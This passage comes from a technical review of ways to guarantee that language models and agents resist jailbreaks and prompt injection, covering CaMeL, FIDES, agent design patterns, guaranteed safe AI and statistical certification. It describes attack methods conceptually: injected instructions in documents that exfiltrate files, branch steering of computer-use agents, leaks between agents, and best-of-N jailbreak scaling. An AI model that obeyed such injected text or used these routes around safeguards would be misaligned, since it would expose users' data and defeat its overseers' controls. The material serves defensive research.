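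A developer can get around the prompt theorem by running a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make sure the filter was safe too, and might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a filter only has to answer yes or no and can block when in doubt. A developer can also monitor the model's internal activity, where the puzzle has already been solved, although the failure of Circuit Breakers suggests that this is hard to do well.

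### How firm the assumptions are

The limits on smoothing and the theorem on rare behaviour do not depend on unproved mathematics. The hardness of verification depends on P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reviewed the question in late November, when nobody had publicly settled it. If a proof of P = NP came with a practical method, that method would make verification fast. It would also break almost all cryptography, including the assumptions behind the theorems on backdoors and filters.

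People trust cryptographic assumptions because many attempts to break them have failed, and some of those attempts now use AI models. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, but said that the US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. A few days earlier, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) had reported a separate, theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two such standards. That attack and one of the backdoor proofs both concern lattices.

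Neither discovery overturns a theorem. The signature result needs only one secure scheme to exist, and a slightly easier lattice problem can still be far too hard to solve. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such stress-testing strengthens cryptography. This testing also examines the foundations of the backdoor and filter theorems, both of which Goldwasser co-wrote.

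### What developers can still guarantee

To be impossible to jailbreak, a model would need a guarantee that holds for all inputs and all attackers. The theorems give good reason to doubt that anyone can provide such a guarantee for a general chatbot. They don't prove that every real chatbot can be jailbroken, and the evidence for that comes from testers' continued success.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that certain wrappers against prompt injection must fail, but the proof covers only those that are continuous (they treat similar prompts similarly) and preserve the model's usefulness. The paper lists what the proof does not cover, including safety training, discontinuous filters and human review, and warns against concluding that defence is futile. A filter that either blocks or passes a prompt is discontinuous, so the theorem does not apply to one of the most common defences. Papers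 that propose defences can be less careful about scope. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a "guaranteed" defence for any language model, based on a theoretical analysis of smoothing. A user would need to know which inputs and attackers the guarantee covers before relying on it.

Developers can still make guarantees for restricted inputs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) does not rule out a rulebook that certifies some safe programs and rejects everything else. Such a rulebook can still be correct, but it will reject some harmless programs. The ACAS Xu proofs are similarly limited to defined regions of flight situations.

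A developer can also restrict the attacker. Verified training removes the dishonest trainer from the threat model, and limits on accounts or queries reduce what an outsider can try. Like cryptographers, defenders of language models can try to make attacks require an impractical amount of computation, but they have no comparable theory for calculating how much an attack would require.

Restricting what the system can do avoids much of this difficulty. If an assistant has no means of sending email, no prompt can make it leak a file by email, however poorly its developer trained the model.

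## Guarantees from the design of the system around the model

Most people want an assistant that can send email, so removing its email tool is rarely an option. Designers of AI agents therefore accept that an attacker may fool the model, and instead try to prove that the system around it will still not carry out a forbidden action. The proof covers the ordinary software between the model and its tools. This software is far smaller than a language model and follows rules that a person wrote, so its designers avoid most of the scaling problems that limit certificates for neural networks.

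These designs are meant to stop prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the text of an incoming email as one stream of words, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it obey only the request. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), the software developer who named the problem, considers a filter that catches 99% of injections a failure because attackers will look for the other 1%. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose instead that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they look for more limited agents that are still useful.

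### A document with instructions in it

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, applies this principle. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the salary file to eve@example.com. An ordinary assistant may obey that line when it reads the notes.

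CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but never the notes. It turns the request into a program in a restricted form of the Python language, which would look roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
name    = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
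file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools, so it can only return text. The planted line can't add a sixth step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the quarantined model read the notes. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

The attacker can still corrupt the data. The planted line may cause the quarantined model to return "salaries" as the document and Eve's address as Bob's, and the unchanged program would then send Eve the file. Willison proposed the split into two models in 2023, and the CaMeL paper later pointed out this weakness.

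CaMeL closes this hole by running the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its label, so "address" carries the label of the notes. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For sending files, the policy might require that the recipient is a trusted contact and has permission to read the attachment. Eve meets neither condition, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the user to approve it.

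The policy needs both conditions. If it covered only recipients, the attacker could leave Bob's address alone and change the document name, and Bob would receive the salary file. Even with both conditions, Bob will receive that file if he has permission to read it, because the policy doesn't forbid this mistake.

The same rules also restrict the assistant when the notes contain no attack. Bob's real address comes from the notes too, so the assistant has to refuse or ask the user unless Bob is already a trusted contact.

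### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" this benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks, with and without its policy checks, and compared it with their own agent, Randori, which always enforces its policies. The table gives their results for the two models they tried with both systems. They ran each of 16 tasks three times without an attack, and also paired the tasks with nine injections. Some of the CaMeL runs did not finish.

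| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

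The policy checks stopped every attack but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate.

The fixed program provides much of the security by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and injection, the attacker needs a step that the program for the user's task would not contain, such as a money transfer when the user wanted a summary of recent payments. A low attack rate on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the policy checks work. But a fixed program can be too permissive. When the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with an option for each tool, and the file's contents determined which tools it used. An attacker who controlled the file could then call any tool unless the policy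 checks blocked it.

Randori completes more tasks because its programs can "endorse" a value, which means marking it as trusted despite its label. The agent must write these exceptions before it reads any outside data, so an injection can't add one. Both attacks that beat Randori exploited a legitimate exception. The user had told the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack but also can't pay a genuine bill, because labels record where a bill came from, not whether it is genuine. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of the whole method, since the same few attacks also got past CaMeL and two other systems.

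Stronger models lose less performance under these restrictions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialist agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The agents ran without policies, so the loss came only from having to write each program before seeing the data.

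The same team also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show immunity, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. An attack success rate like this one, or those in developers' system cards, measures how often attacks work on the model. CaMeL's guarantee is supposed to hold even when an attack works on the model, so a benchmark whose attacks no longer work can't test that guarantee.

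Fixed attacks also make weaker defences look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise each injection based on whether earlier versions had worked. Many defences that had looked strong against the fixed attacks let far more of the revised ones through, though some designs that restrict the agent's actions remained effective. Attacks succeeded most often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, without naming an action. People often give agents such instructions because they save effort.

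### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model fixes the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planning model chooses one step at a time and can use earlier results to do so.

Information-flow control, a long-established technique in computer security, tracks how data moves through a program and blocks forbidden movements. In FIDES, every message and value has a label that records who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the system combines two values, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

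If the planning model read every untrusted email directly, it would soon lose permission to use its tools. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text. When the planner needs information from the text, it can query an isolated model whose answer is restricted. For example, it can check whether an email contains a meeting request and receive only "yes" or "no". An attacker can make that answer false but cannot use it to pass an instruction to the planner.

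On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, after Costa and colleagues had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. Averaged over the benchmark's four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks with its policies on, and the basic agent completed 42% under the same policies. This is the 8% improvement that Costa and colleagues report. Without policies, the basic agent completed 84%, so a company that currently has no protection would see its completion rate fall by about 34 percentage points if it adopted FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under the same policies doubled to 16 points.

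The zero also depends on a favourable choice of labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack that used it. Engineers building a real product have to work out for themselves where attackers can write, and attacks could get through any place they miss.

With the policies on, no injections succeeded, even against the basic agent. The security came from the policies, and FIDES contributed by letting the agent do more work under them.

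### Six ways to restrict an agent

Many products don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL or FIDES. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, ranging from one where the model chooses from a fixed list of actions to one where it writes a full program. They apply these designs to ten cases, including a booking assistant and a tool that screens job applications.

| Design | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still do |
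|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of an email it sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get one document misclassified |
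| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

The map-reduce design works well for tasks such as collecting a month's invoices. An isolated model checks whether each file is an invoice, and another part of the system emails the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can't make the agent fetch other files, though it can be misclassified as an invoice. Its author could achieve the same by submitting a fake invoice.

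A company needs to know what an agent is for before it can choose among these designs. A customer service bot can work from a fixed list of actions, but such a list would be too restrictive for an assistant that must handle any request.

### Where the protection ends

A flaw in the interpreter can break the guarantee even when the design is sound. Garby and colleagues found such a flaw in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program starts with the public value "rich = true" and changes it to false if the customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the interpreter never marks the value as secret. If the program then sends an email only when "rich" is true, the email reveals that the balance is high. An injection couldn't write this program, so the practical danger is limited, but CaMeL's labels are supposed to protect the balance whatever the program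 does.

Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants over Slack, after planting an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the database contents as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data and its labels between agents through a separate channel. In their tests, average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with the separate channel.

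Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to restrict. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan covering every situation the agent might meet, without seeing the screen. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can steer the agent into the wrong branch. For example, most plans include a step to close any cookie notice, so an attacker can design an advertisement that looks like one and leads to a malicious website. A policy can't easily stop this, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting in advance what each branch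 may do, such as which websites it may open.

Asking the user to approve risky actions makes security depend on the user's judgment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges the same risk. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Even a careful user is at risk if the approval covers too much. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an assistant that asks Alice to approve a reply and then unlocks the email tool for one message. An injected instruction can use that message to send Alice's private data, after which the system blocks her real reply. The approval should instead cover only the exact message Alice saw, so that an injected email can get through only if it is identical to that message.

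Someone also has to write and update the policies. A policy that is too loose permits leaks, and users will look for ways around one that is too strict. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such rules.

None of these systems guarantees that an answer is true. A malicious email can make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, and a calendar entry can change the text of an email the user asked for. FIDES blocks neither attack if the policy allows untrusted text in the summary or email. People who use an assistant mainly to summarise documents therefore get little protection for the summaries themselves.

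The guarantee does not cover jailbreaks by the user. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so they do not block a request for help with a weapon. They also treat an attacker's text as trusted if the user innocently copies it into the request. The developer still needs refusal training and filters for these cases, and these have all the weaknesses that attack research has exposed.

### Proving the design correct

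The CaMeL paper does not prove a theorem about the system, and describes formal proof as a "crucial direction" for later work. Any such theorem needs a definition of a leak that still lets the assistant be useful. The strictest definition would count any influence of private data on what an outsider can see as a leak. That would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests, since its replies reveal when the user is free.

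Dongol's solution is to compare the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but a model that never obeys injected instructions. The real agent passes if an injection reveals only what the attacker could have learned from the imaginary agent in some other way. For example, if Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that extracts the calendar doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have obtained it by requesting a meeting. An injection that extracts her password reset code does count, because the imaginary agent would not have revealed it.

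Dongol proves that, under certain conditions, no plan can leak in this sense if the system withdraws every tool that an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The theorem covers every way the model might misread the text, but it assumes that each injection triggers only a single tool call and that the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the system's responses. The timing matters because an agent that reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its email tool could be made to send out the secret before the tool is withdrawn.

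The proof checker Isabelle has verified the theorem, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents. Garby and colleagues went further, using another checker, Lean, to prove their theorems about the actual program that calls the language model. Their proof rules out the kind of flaw they found in CaMeL, in which a skipped step leaks a secret.

These theorems apply only if the surrounding system meets their assumptions. Dongol lists seven, and a product can violate them in ordinary ways. For example, if showing a reply to the user also loads an image from the attacker's website, the attacker can learn something the proof doesn't account for. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers isn't a trusted source, even if the system labels it as one.

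### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from email assistants to AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues set out the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

1. A world model describes how the system's environment behaves, including the effects of the system's own actions.
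2. A safety specification describes precisely which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

The guarantee may be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For an email assistant, the specification might be that private files reach only people with permission to read them. The world model would cover what each tool does and who can edit each source of data. The verifier would be a proof about the interpreter. For an electricity grid controller, the world model would need to include power lines, generators and changes in demand.

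The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known attempt to build such systems. In the programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. One group of teams would build mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A second would develop AI that could use these tools, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do this. A third would apply the resulting "gatekeeper" AI to problems such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

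In November 2025, ARIA dropped the £18 million project in its original form and put its effort into expanding the mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that investing in specialised ones no longer made sense. In 2026, Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director, and an update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announced that the applications would focus mainly on cybersecurity. The programme has produced a suite of tools, which ARIA still has to develop into open infrastructure that others can use.

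The change of plan supports one of the programme's assumptions, that AI would become good at the mathematical work. It doesn't yet show that the approach can make an AI system safe in a hospital or on an electricity grid, which would be a much harder test than securing software.

### The problem of specification

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that describing what "safe" means and how the world works is a bigger obstacle than proof, and that a proof is worthless if either description is wrong.

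*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation sponsored that year, concludes that the meaning of safety depends on the context. It gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but could cause serious harm in the home of a person who needs assistance. The report also concludes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. To prove that a system doesn't give harmful advice, for example, a developer would need a model of what each reader might do with each answer.

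Language models can help write specifications, but they often get the meaning wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a test in which models translated ordinary task descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 25% to 34% of the translations kept the intended meaning. A mistranslation can still be grammatically valid, so a verifier would accept it and prove the wrong property.

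A specification can also be correct about each action without ensuring that the whole task is done safely and correctly. In one study in the review, a monitor blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handled customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the main claims in this literature their lowest certainty rating. It is still a reason to doubt that a list of forbidden actions is enough to define safety.

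Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs to describe only as much of the world as the specification in question requires, and that it can err on the side of caution. If engineers don't know how quickly demand for electricity will rise, they can include every rate that might occur and prove that the controller can handle them all. The proof then holds as long as the true rate is in that range. An overcautious model will make the system reject some safe actions, but the proof will still hold.

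This reply is convincing for machines with a limited job and well-understood surroundings. For example, researchers have already proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, for defined ranges of flight situations. The reply is much weaker for a general chatbot, because nobody knows how to set a conservative bound on what people might do with its answers.

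### When proofs become cheap

Dongol's formal development runs to about 31,600 lines. Until recently, work of this kind took specialists months or years, so critics could also object that the proofs were too expensive. By 2026, AI systems could write long proofs for checkers such as Lean and Isabelle with a small fraction of the human labour previously needed. Users don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

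The case for verifying the software around a model is much stronger when proofs are easy to produce. An interpreter like CaMeL's is small, and its designers can define exactly what its labels should do. Companies can now reasonably aim to prove such a component correct and to repeat the proof after every update. A purchaser could also run the proof checker, and would then not need to trust the developer's own tests of that component. Easier proofs also help explain why ARIA chose cybersecurity, where much of the "world" that engineers have to model is other software.

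A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but the definitions may be too weak. In Dongol's example, an assistant holds a secret number and tells anyone who guesses it whether the guess is right. An injection makes the assistant send the number. Under Dongol's basic definition this isn't a leak, because for any two possible numbers, some guess would have distinguished them. In practice, the attacker learns from one email what might otherwise have taken thousands of guesses. A stricter definition avoids this by requiring that the attacker's messages to the imaginary agent don't depend on the secret. But a machine-checked proof that used the basic definition would still be valid, and a company could publish it in good faith.

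Proofs that take little effort to produce can help engineers find such mistakes. Engineers can try a draft specification on small cases where they already know the right verdict, as Dongol does with the 25 example agents. They can also ask an AI system to prove that the draft permits something it should forbid. If it succeeds, they know what to fix, but if it fails, the specification may still be wrong in a way that nobody thought to try. A skilled person therefore has to keep looking for bad definitions, much as a red team looks for jailbreaks.

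## Statistical guarantees from sampling

A developer who can't prove that a chatbot will never give harmful help can still test it many times and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The calculation needs no access to the model's internals and works for a model of any size, but the limit applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs.

### What a clean run of tests shows

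Suppose testers attack a model 1,000 times and never succeed. Let p be the true success rate, and assume that the attempts are independent and all have this same chance of success. The chance of 1,000 failures in a row is then

(1 − p)^1,000.

If p were 0.3%, this chance would be just under 5%, and it would be smaller for any larger p. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. For n clean attempts, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Testers who always follow this rule will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

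If some attacks succeed, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the highest success rate that would still produce so few successes 5% of the time. One success in 1,000 attempts gives an upper limit of about 0.5%, and three give about 0.8%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this method to set an upper limit on the share of attacks that a filter misses. Small samples give loose limits even with no errors. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, no errors in 41 cases gave a limit of 7%, and none in 22 gave 13%.

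A limit of 0.3% is weak protection against a persistent attacker. The limit is defined as the rate at which 1,000 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so someone who makes 1,000 attempts at that rate will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

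Even in ordinary use, a failure rate of one in a million would cause about 1,000 failures in a billion queries. Testers would need three million queries without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a billion queries is at most 5%, they would need about 58 billion queries without a failure.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

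No developer can run 58 billion tests and check the answers, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rates that are too low to measure directly by sampling.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly generated answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth. The team takes the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and calculates a score for each,

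ψ = −log(−log p),

where p is now the elicitation probability. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that these scores will often fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

For example, suppose the worst 1% of queries produce a harmful answer at least once in a million samples, and the worst 0.1% at least once in 32,000. These rates are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴·⁵, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The straight line implies it will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce a harmful answer about once in 340 samples.

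The main experiments tested Claude models on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were wrong by at least 3,000-fold on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

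Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without generating answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated answers and searched them for telltale keywords. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its samples. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test, so forecasting for billions of queries would mean extrapolating much further. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt.

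Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, forecast something different, the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once when an attacker tries many random variations of each. They fitted the curve

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants for each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rose from 41% of 159 requests after 100 attempts to 78% after 10,000. These two points imply a b of about 0.28, which would put success near 88% after 100,000 attempts. When the team fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the result after 7,200 or 10,000, the average error was 4.6 percentage points. But the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

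The curve arises because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%, for an average of about 5%. If every request had that average rate, 99% would succeed within 100 attempts. With the mix, only about 55% would, because nearly all of the hard half would still not have succeeded. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a suitable spread of very hard requests produces Hughes and colleagues' curve, and that one version of Llama 3 lacks such a spread and doesn't follow the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow such a clean curve at all. There is therefore decent evidence for forecasting success rates at ten times as many attempts, but not at hundreds or thousands of times as many.

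### Estimates from a model's internals

Both forecasts rely on behaviour that testers can already observe at a low rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion from 65,536 runs of a model. Ordinary sampling would miss most such outputs with that many runs. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and asked how often a random input would make the model choose a particular next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input.

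One approach, importance sampling, uses the model's gradients to find inputs that make the rare token more likely and draws them more often. If the method draws an input 1,000 times as often as the input would normally appear, a success on it counts as a thousandth of a success, so the estimate remains correct on average.

The other approach works even if no real sample produces the rare token. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's internal activity just before it chose a token, split each record into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and they counted how many would produce the rare token.

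Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton measured the error as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 on this measure, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. This is appropriate when underestimating a danger is the worse mistake. However, the measure is undefined for estimates of zero, and many of the raw estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer investigating an unknown danger would not have those probabilities.

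Wu and Hilton remain interested in the internal approach because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Testers cannot feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but they can easily estimate how often that code appears by treating the outputs as random. A backdoor could pose a similar problem.

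The experiments covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent of each other, so they differ greatly from a conversation about weapons. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities in the same range by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, eight steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the step before, give a probability of one in 100 million. Like the earlier experiments, it estimates the chance of a particular token.

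### Setting a filter's threshold

Conformal risk control uses samples to choose a setting for a system so that its expected loss stays below a limit. The loss must be bounded and must never rise as the setting becomes stricter. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies this method to a safety guardrail for language models.

Take a filter that gives each prompt a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. The developer wants it to miss at most 1% of harmful prompts and has 999 known harmful prompts for calibration. The loss is 1 for a missed prompt and 0 for a blocked one. The rule is to choose the least strict threshold for which

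(missed prompts + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 0.01.

The filter may therefore miss at most nine of the 999 prompts. The extra 1 in the formula is there because the filter might also miss the next prompt.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the next harmful prompt could equally well have been any of the calibration prompts. If so, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the prompts are ranked by suspicion. The filter misses it only if it falls in one of the ten least suspicious places, which has a 1% chance of happening.

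This 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With nine misses allowed, about one set in 20 would produce a filter that misses more than 1.6% of harmful prompts. A developer who wants 95% confidence that its own filter misses no more than 1% can allow only four misses. Neither rule limits false positives.

A guarantee for one filter doesn't automatically cover a product with several stages. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) considers systems in which one model either answers a query or passes it to another model. If three stages each contribute errors on up to 1% of all queries, the product could make errors on up to 3%. The developer has to set an error limit for the whole product and divide it among the stages.

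### Certificates for random prompts and conversations

Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois uses binomial limits to produce what it calls quantitative certificates, which give a range for the probability that a model behaves well or badly on prompts from a specified distribution. An early version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), calls it "futile" to check that responses are fair on all inputs, because there will always be some inputs that produce biased responses.

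In the published version of *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently to prompts that vary only in a person's gender or race. For each certificate, they sampled 50 random variations of known jailbreaks, put them in front of the prompts, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased response. GPT-4's responses to the gender prompts were unbiased 99.9% of the time with one standard jailbreak, but with the random variations the average interval was 80% to 96%. The random variations exposed a weakness that the fixed jailbreak had missed, and each certificate takes only a minute or two.

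Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the method to conversations. For each harmful goal, they collected 100 milder questions on related subjects and defined several ways of randomly stringing them together. A conversation counted as a failure if any answer revealed the harmful information. The table gives the median 95% range for the probability of failure across 40 cybercrime goals. Each range is based on 50 conversations.

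| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Related questions | Related questions that end close to the goal | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

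If none of the 50 conversations fails, the certified range for the failure rate is 0 to 7.1%, so no model could have been certified at a failure rate of 1%. Certificates based on so few conversations are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. DeepSeek-R1's lower limit of 72% is strong evidence of a serious problem. Nova Premier's upper limit of 7.1% still allows for one conversation in 14 to fail. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), from the same group, therefore reports an upper limit on how often an agent chooses its tools safely. If that limit is low, the agent can't be reliable.

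Other methods avoid sampling error but still have a narrow scope. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates bounds by adding up the probabilities a model assigns to its possible responses. These bounds are certain, but each covers only one prompt.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

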